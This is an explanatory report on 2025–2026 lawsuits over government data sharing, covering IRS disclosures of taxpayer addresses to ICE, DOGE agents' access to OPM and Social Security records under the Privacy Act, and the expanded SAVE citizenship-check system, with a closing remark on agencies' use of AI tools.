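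There is strong evidence that Palantir helps individual agencies search records from many sources, but little evidence of a single government-wide database. The known contracts are for separate systems. On April 21, 2026, American Oversight (2026) sued the IRS, the Social Security Administration, ICE, Homeland Security and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for records showing how they share and use personal data through Palantir's systems.

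The API and the ICE agreement seem to have operated separately in 2025. In August, the IRS matched names against a file ICE had supplied and sent ICE the addresses. It did not award the main API contract until September. The two could still be connected, since ProPublica reported in July 2025 that the IRS was working with ICE to provide data "on demand".

### The agreement to give addresses to ICE

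On February 18, 2025, ICE asked the IRS to help it locate about 700,000 people with final deportation orders. It requested their addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and internet address data. IRS lawyers found that the request did not meet the law's conditions, and the agency refused.

The relevant law, section 6103(i), lets the IRS give some information to federal officials investigating crimes other than tax crimes. Judge Indira Talwani explained in a Massachusetts case, *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Bessent* (2026), that officials need a court order to see what taxpayers themselves have told the IRS, such as their income. Under paragraph (i)(2), officials can get other information with only a written request. Congress decided in 1982 that a taxpayer's identity, including the address, counts as "other" information for this purpose.

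The written request must come from the head of the agency or another listed official. It must give the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the criminal law under which the agency is investigating, and the specific reason the information may be relevant. The IRS may disclose the information only to staff "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, who may use it solely for that purpose. Deportation is normally a civil matter, so it does not qualify, but refusing to leave within 90 days of a final deportation order can be a crime.

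ICE wanted addresses, but the law requires whoever is asking to supply one. For this reason, the IRS's manual told staff until April 2025 that they could not honour requests for addresses alone. Talwani cited a 1982 memo by the White House counsel, Fred Fielding, which explained a change made to the law that year. If the police seized a suspect's financial papers and sent them to the IRS, investigators could later ask for those papers in writing. The IRS could hardly send them without saying whose they were, and it knew the name and address from a tax return. The change let the IRS include the name and address with the papers. On this reading, Congress never meant this paragraph of the law as a way to find people, and another paragraph, which requires a court order, already covers the search for fugitives.

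The other reading also makes some sense. ICE might have a five-year-old address for a suspect and want the current one. It could satisfy the rule by supplying the old address, and might still learn the new one from the answer.

On April 7, 2025, the two agencies signed an agreement based on this second view. ICE would send the IRS the names and addresses of people under criminal investigation, and the IRS would send back their latest addresses. According to Wyden and his colleagues, several senior IRS officials, including the acting commissioner, Melanie Krause, appear to have resigned or been moved because of the agreement.

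In mid-June, ICE asked the IRS about its "full alien population" of more than seven million people. An ICE official wrote that the main goal was "to enrich" the agency's data, which is hard to reconcile with seven million separate criminal investigations. The IRS refused again. On June 27, ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. A Treasury official then told the IRS to get approval from a different lawyer than the one who had been handling the requests, and the new lawyer approved it the same day. On August 7, the IRS sent ICE about 47,000 addresses.

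### How the IRS matched the records

The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) gives the exact figure as 47,289, or under 4% of the people ICE had asked about. The IRS found 42,695 of them by matching the name and taxpayer number in ICE's file with its own records. Its program checked only that the address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postcode, and did not compare the addresses themselves.

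In February 2026, the IRS admitted that some entries in that field were useless because they read "Unknown Address" or had no street name or number. It estimated that this affected less than 5% of the addresses it had disclosed, which would be fewer than about 2,400 people.

The smaller of the two numbers counts requests in which ICE probably gave no proper address, so it is closer to the number of disclosures that a check would have stopped. The larger one, 42,695, counts disclosures that the IRS made without checking, and is the better measure of the IRS's conduct. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who was hearing a case against the IRS in Washington, had already found that disclosing addresses without this check broke the law, and she called the admission "a significant development".

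### Why the appeals court seemed to rule both ways

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to block the arrangement on February 24, 2026. On September 8, the court upheld an order blocking it.

Immigrant service groups, with lawyers from the consumer organisation Public Citizen, brought the February case, *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, to challenge the agreement as written. The judges held that the groups could not challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act because it only restated duties in the tax code. They also found the text of paragraph (i)(2) "crystal clear" in requiring the IRS to provide an address when it receives a valid request. They saw no need to consult the history of the 1982 change, and gave little weight to the IRS's old manual. But they stressed that the paragraph has strict conditions, and declined to consider the newly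 admitted errors because the groups had not challenged how the IRS carried out the agreement. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* (2026) noted that the groups had now lost twice.

The September case, *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. IRS*, was about what the IRS actually did. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, which helps low-income taxpayers, brought it with the small business network Main Street Alliance and two unions, the Communications Workers of America and the National Federation of Federal Employees. Democracy Forward represented them. In November 2025, Kollar-Kotelly granted a preliminary injunction, which applies until the final judgment. It allows the IRS to share tax information with Homeland Security under paragraph (i)(2) only in strict compliance with the law.

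The appeals judges agreed with Kollar-Kotelly for two main reasons. First, the address check was missing. Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* quotes them as writing that "any random five or nine digits" would have satisfied the IRS's program. Second, ICE had named a single employee to receive the data for all 1.28 million cases. At one minute per case, the work would take that employee more than ten years.

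The government argued that an investigation can begin with a "high-level view" of data, and that an employee who takes that view is personally engaged in the investigation. Some fraud inquiries do start this way, but the argument fits paragraph (i)(2) badly. The law requires a specific reason why each disclosure may be relevant, and Kollar-Kotelly read "personally and directly" as excluding someone who merely passes the data along.

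The two rulings are consistent. Judge Patricia Millett sat on both panels and joined both decisions. When the government's lawyer relied on the February ruling in the later case, she told him that the IRS's sworn description of its procedure was "exhibit A" for the policy's existence, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS-DHS Data Sharing Execution Questioned by Appeals Court*. Together, the rulings mean that ICE can still obtain addresses if it supplies a real address for each person and names the staff working on each case, which probably rules out requests for a million people at a time.

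The judges also warned the IRS in the September opinion that it was "now on notice twice over" and that wilful disclosures can bring civil and criminal penalties, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. A future official who approved the same procedure would find it hard to claim ignorance.

### The addresses ICE already has

The Washington injunction binds only the IRS, because the plaintiffs did not sue ICE. In the Massachusetts case, Talwani barred ICE and Homeland Security on February 5, 2026, from viewing, using or passing on the tax information they had received under the agreement. She did not extend the order to Social Security, because the evidence did not show that it had shared tax information with ICE or was likely to. Four community organisations brought the case: the Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern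 Massachusetts, the National Korean American Service and Education Consortium, the National Parents Union and the UndocuBlack Network. Their lawyers came from the Asian Law Caucus, Greater Boston Legal Services and the firm Keker, Van Nest & Peters, according to Greater Boston Legal Services' *Federal Court Blocks ICE Abuse of Protected Taxpayer Information*.

Members of Congress supported the challengers in all three cases, in briefs led by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus. The brief in the Washington appeal had 115 signatories, according to the caucus's *D.C. Circuit Sides with CHC and 115 Members of Congress* (2026), and the one in the Massachusetts appeal had 85. In the Massachusetts brief, the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026) argued that Congress had previously rejected proposals to open tax records to immigration enforcement, and that ICE had also broken a separate rule requiring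 agencies that receive tax information to restrict who can see it.

The government appealed Talwani's order to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. According to Shaw's *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*, the government argued in August that the tax code authorises the disclosures and that the organisations lack standing, meaning they have not shown a concrete injury of their own. The judges heard the case on October 7, 2026, and do not appear to have ruled by early December. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that they repeatedly suggested at the hearing that the government's reading of the criminal investigation exception could let it seek almost anyone's tax returns.

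## What did the lawsuits over DOGE's access achieve?

The lawsuits kept DOGE agents away from some records for a while and forced the government to reveal much of what the agents had done. In October 2026, a federal judge ruled that OPM had broken the law by giving the agents access, but OPM had already withdrawn it. The main cases stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Case | Who brought or supported it | Records at issue | Latest result |
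|---|---|---|---|
| *AFGE v. OPM* | American Federation of Government Employees, a union of administrative judges and federal workers, with EFF as counsel | Federal personnel records | Judge ruled the access unlawful on October 20, 2026, but has not decided the remedy |
| *AFSCME v. SSA* | Two unions and the Alliance for Retired Americans, with Democracy Forward as counsel | Social Security records | Appeals court vacated the injunction in April 2026; evidence-gathering goes on |
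| *AFT v. Bessent* | American Federation of Teachers and others | Records at Education, OPM and the Treasury | Appeals panel ruled for the government in 2025; the full court later rejected part of its reasoning |
| *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor* | Unions and non-profits | Records at Labor, Health and Human Services and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Judge denied both sides summary judgment in March 2026 |
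| *League of Women Voters v. DHS* | League of Women Voters and EPIC | Citizenship and Social Security records | Supreme Court let the system run during the appeal, September 25, 2026 |

### Is access alone an injury?

The union members needed a concrete injury to have standing to sue. They could not show that anyone had published their records or stolen their identities, so their lawyers argued that the access itself was the injury. Courts accept a new kind of injury if it closely resembles one that people could traditionally sue over. The lawyers compared the access to "intrusion upon seclusion", the civil wrong of intentionally intruding on another person's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Going through a stranger's wallet counts, even if the intruder tells no one what was in it.

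The Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Maryland and four other states, has given conflicting answers on whether people have standing to sue over this access. In 2025, a panel of its judges concluded in *AFT v. Bessent* that the plaintiffs probably lacked standing. The panel reasoned that snooping harms people because they know someone has singled them out, and that each plaintiff was only "one row" in databases with millions of rows.

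The full court took up the question again in the Social Security case, *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026). Nine of the fifteen judges found that the plaintiffs probably had standing. Judge Toby Heytens, writing for them, pointed out that most examples in the standard legal summary of this wrong don't mention whether the victim knew about it. He added that a trespasser is still trespassing when the owner is out.

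The government's better argument was that the plaintiffs did not object when ordinary Social Security employees used the same files, so it should not matter which government employees had access. Heytens replied that a patient is injured when a psychiatrist gives the patient's private journal to the office janitor, even though the janitor and the psychiatrist work in the same office.

Heytens's example is persuasive, but the janitor in it reads the journal, while many DOGE agents may never have looked at a particular plaintiff's file. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026), Judge Julius Richardson objected that DOGE agents had only "generalized access to a vast database". Five other judges joined his opinion. His point is strongest for files nobody opened, and weaker if an agent can run a program over every record.

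The *AFT* panel had also made preliminary injunctions harder to win. It gave the example of a plaintiff who must win on five independent issues and has a 75% chance on each, which makes the chance of winning on all five about 24%. But legal issues are often connected. A judge who thinks that DOGE agents had no need for the records is also more likely to find the intrusion offensive, so the real odds may be much better than 24%. The full court told judges not to do this calculation.

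### Were DOGE agents employees who needed the records?

In June 2025, Judge Denise Cote examined both parts of the need-to-know exception, employment and need, in *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Office of Personnel Management*, the case over personnel records.

To decide whom an agent worked for, Cote looked at the actual work and who supervised it, as well as the paperwork. OPM had appointed one agent, whom the court papers call OPM-6, for 180 days. He was also on loan to the DOGE Service and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and had an appointment at Social Security. Cote thought he probably did not count as an OPM employee, which would make it unlawful to give him the records even if he needed them. But three others, including OPM's chief information officer, Greg Hogan, appeared to be OPM employees, so the plaintiffs also had to show that the agents did not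 need the records.

The plaintiffs had good evidence that the agents did not need the access they were given. On January 27, 2025, OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, asked for administrative access for three agents. He wrote that "we don't have immediate plans to change anything" but that they might need to move quickly. Hogan later testified that staff could grant an urgent request within minutes, so there was little reason to grant access in advance. An audit found that by March 6 only four of the people concerned had logged in to any of the systems. Cote concluded that a possible future need does not meet the Privacy Act's requirement.

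The government said the agents were there to modernise OPM's computers. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at OPM, testified that he had worked on modernisation at two departments without seeing the personal data in their systems. His teams had tested their changes without real data. The government then said that three agents had entered the recruitment system to add pop-up reminders about the federal hiring freeze. This is a believable reason to use that system, but it does not explain why the agents needed administrative control of it or access to the others.

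These questions depend heavily on the facts about each agent, so Cote's answer does not settle them for other agencies. In the case over the Labor and health departments, Judge John Bates found that the two sides still disagreed about facts that mattered, including whether the agents were agency employees. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that he had already refused two requests for emergency orders.

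### Could the harm wait for a final judgment?

A judge grants a preliminary injunction only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm before the case ends. Cote found such harm at OPM because people had access to health, bank and family details they had no credible need to see, and every unnecessary account with broad powers gave hackers another way in. Paying the workers later would not remove that risk.

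Heytens and two colleagues disagreed in the Social Security case. They accepted that the access was an injury but thought a court could remedy it later by awarding damages or ordering the DOGE agents to destroy what they had obtained.

Both remedies have weaknesses. A pensioner whose file someone merely opened probably cannot prove the actual damage the Privacy Act requires. An order to destroy copies works only if the agency knows where they are. The three judges relied on a record from early 2025, which described a team of eleven people inside the government. Before they ruled, the government admitted that DOGE agents had also used an outside server, but the judges held that they had to work with the facts the trial judge had.

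### The personnel records case

EFF's clients sued on February 11, 2025. OPM's leaders had demanded access for DOGE agents on the evening of Trump's inauguration, in what one account described as a "911-esque call". OPM eventually gave the agents access to fourteen systems holding records on tens of millions of current, former and aspiring federal workers.

Cote found that OPM had probably violated two parts of the Privacy Act, the ban on disclosure and the duty to protect records. Only four of the people given access had completed the required security training beforehand. For a time, DOGE engineers had administrative control of some databases while the staff who normally ran them had lost theirs. Cote thought these failures resembled the ones behind OPM's 2015 breach, in which hackers took background-check information on more than 21 million people. An agency can violate the duty to protect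 records even if none are stolen, and nobody showed that DOGE's access had led to a similar theft.

On June 20, 2025, a judge blocked DOGE agents' access to workers' data at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). OPM then asked her to dismiss the case, saying that only five DOGE agents still worked there, that none of them could see the data and that it had added new security measures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*, she refused because OPM could drop the measures once the case was over.

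On October 20, 2026, Cote granted the workers summary judgment on their claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which rested on the same two violations. Rogelberg (2026), in Fortune, quotes her as saying that the defendants "barely defend" the legality of the access. She also rejected the modernisation argument. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026), she found that the government had never explained why this work needed personal data when earlier projects had not. She added that nothing in the record showed that modernisation had prompted OPM to give such sweeping access.

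The government won a small victory on one claim, that DOGE itself had exceeded its legal powers. Cote had said in 2025 that the claim would probably fail because the workers could already get what they needed through an order against OPM, and EFF had not sought summary judgment on it.

Cote has not yet decided what to order. According to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026), the government argued in July 2026 that no further relief was necessary because no DOGE agent still had access to the plaintiffs' records and OPM had found no evidence that anyone had extracted or improperly shared them. DOGE's temporary organisation also expired that month. Cote replied that this "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chance of a repeat, since the DOGE Service still exists. She also noted that OPM tended to make improvements just in time for deadlines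 in the lawsuit.

OPM's assurance that nobody extracted data is some evidence, but it depends on the quality of the agency's records. Cote found in 2025 that the March audit was not entirely reliable, and that career staff sometimes pulled data for DOGE agents, who then had no reason to log in themselves. The workers want the court to order the deletion of any extracted data. EFF (2026) also asked for a ban on giving employees access merely because of a "need to be prepared". That ban would probably help more than a deletion order, because it would still apply if OPM is right that nobody took anything. Trujillo (2026) wrote for EFF in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that OPM should still "clean up the cybersecurity mess it created". Cote does not appear to have ruled on the remedy by early December.

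### The Social Security case

The plaintiffs in the Social Security case, who represent about seven million people, won restrictions on DOGE's access that lasted about eleven weeks, going by the dates in Democracy Forward's *Motion for Discovery* (2026). Judge Ellen Hollander, in Maryland, first restricted access on March 20, 2025 and replaced that order with a preliminary injunction in April. The government told the Supreme Court that DOGE needed the records to find fraud and mistaken payments (The Washington Times, 2025), and on June 6 the justices suspended the injunction in a short, unsigned order.

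On January 16, 2026, the government told Hollander that some of what it had said in 2025 was wrong or incomplete. Swift (2026), a Democracy Forward lawyer, sent the corrections to the appeals court. They included these admissions:

- DOGE agents shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company's server that Social Security had not approved, from March 7 to March 17, 2025. The agency does not know exactly what they put there or whether it still exists.
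- On March 3, an agent emailed Homeland Security a locked file that probably held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people. He copied in Steve Davis, a senior DOGE adviser, and a DOGE agent at the Labor Department. The agency could not open the file and does not know whether either of them had the password.
- One agent searched personal records on the morning of March 24, four days after Hollander's first order. Two others received new access while that order was in force. One never used it, and the agency does not know whether the other did.
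- An agent signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political advocacy group that wanted to find voter fraud and overturn election results in some states. He sent it to the group on March 24.

The last admission is the most troubling because the conduct had nothing to do with improving Social Security. Emails suggest that the group may have wanted agents to match Social Security data to voter rolls, but the agency said it had not seen evidence that any data reached the group. The agency referred two matters to the office that enforces the Hatch Act, which limits political activity by federal employees. It also said it had believed its earlier statements when it made them. It learned of the agreement only in November 2025, during an unrelated review.

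Whistleblowers have made more serious allegations. In August 2025, Charles Borges, then the agency's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE agents had put a copy of the Numident, the master file of everyone with a Social Security number, in a cloud system without independent security oversight. The agency said it knew of no breach. In March 2026, The Washington Post reported another whistleblower's claim that a former DOGE agent said he had taken Social Security data to a new job. Democracy Forward (2026) cited a later version of the article, whose headline said he had used a thumb drive. The government responded that the Post had not independently confirmed the accusations, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland (2026).

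The Fourth Circuit vacated Hollander's injunction on April 10, 2026, by nine votes to six. The nine judges in this majority were not the same nine who found standing:

| Judges | Did the plaintiffs probably have standing? | Should the court vacate the injunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Heytens and two others | Yes | Yes, because they had not shown irreparable harm |
| Richardson, Wilkinson and four others | No | Yes, mainly because the Supreme Court had already suspended it |
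| King, Wynn and four others | Yes | No |

The ruling changed little, since the injunction had not protected anyone since June 2025. Judge Robert King thought the court should have considered the corrections because the government had given Hollander "patently false information", according to GovExec's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data*. Heytens called the admissions "alarming" but left them for Hollander to consider. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson warned against treating the whistleblower's report as fact before anyone had tested it.

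Hollander let the plaintiffs begin discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. The Social Security Administration argued in its *Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team, and that the complaint was about whether the access was lawful, not about any misuse. The second point is a fair reading of the complaint, but what the agents did with the data is also evidence of whether they needed it. Hollander (2026) rejected the motion on June 26. If the plaintiffs get testimony under oath, it may be the best chance of settling whether the whistleblowers' allegations are true.

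### The citizenship-check system

EPIC was a plaintiff in the case over SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Homeland Security system that agencies have used since 1986 to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. In May 2025, following an order from Trump about elections, the government connected SAVE to Social Security records, added citizens born in the United States and allowed bulk searches. A state election office can now upload its voters' details, which SAVE sends to Social Security. Social Security looks for a match and returns each person's citizenship status. If SAVE cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, the office must ask that person for proof.

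Social Security's records often become outdated when an immigrant becomes a citizen. Democracy Docket's *In latest win for voters, appeals court rejects bid to revive DHS* reported that officials had checked more than 67 million registered voters and the system had flagged thousands, many of whom were eligible citizens. Those flagged were a small share of the total, but a wrongly flagged citizen can lose the right to vote. Judge Sooknanan (2026), in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, found that some of the plaintiffs' members had lost their registrations this way. On June 22, 2026, she struck down the expanded system for violating the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act.

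The Supreme Court suspended her order on September 25, by six votes to three, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority accepted that the plaintiffs probably had standing but thought they would probably lose. A 1996 immigration law provides that, "notwithstanding" any other law, no agency or official may restrict the sharing of citizenship information with Homeland Security. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson answered that the law stops officials from creating restrictions but does not cancel those Congress wrote. The decision is temporary and covers only citizenship and immigration status, so it does little to help an agency that wants bank or medical records. But it shows that another statute can override the Privacy Act even when the plaintiffs can show real errors.

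### Other cases, and AI

EPIC had less success with its own suit against OPM and the Treasury. A federal judge in Virginia refused to block DOGE's access in February 2025. A judge in Washington let a proposed class action over federal employees' data continue, according to Law360's *DOGE Data-Privacy Suit Survives Reconsideration Bid*. In October 2025, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the Department of Agriculture from withholding money from states that would not hand over food-aid recipients' data. In August 2025, another federal judge in California blocked Homeland Security from using some states' Medicaid data for deportations, but in December he allowed it to receive basic details such as addresses.

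The groups also tried to find out what DOGE was doing. EPIC made requests about AI, and in April 2025 the ACLU sued the Social Security Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs for records about DOGE's access. In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a separate case about whether DOGE can keep its own records from the public.

No court appears to have decided whether the Privacy Act allows an agency to analyse personal records with AI. The ruling on the humanities grants was not based on privacy. Cote's ruling could still limit AI use indirectly, because an employee who doesn't need a record cannot lawfully receive it to put into an AI tool. The ruling would not stop an employee who does need the record from using an AI tool to analyse it.
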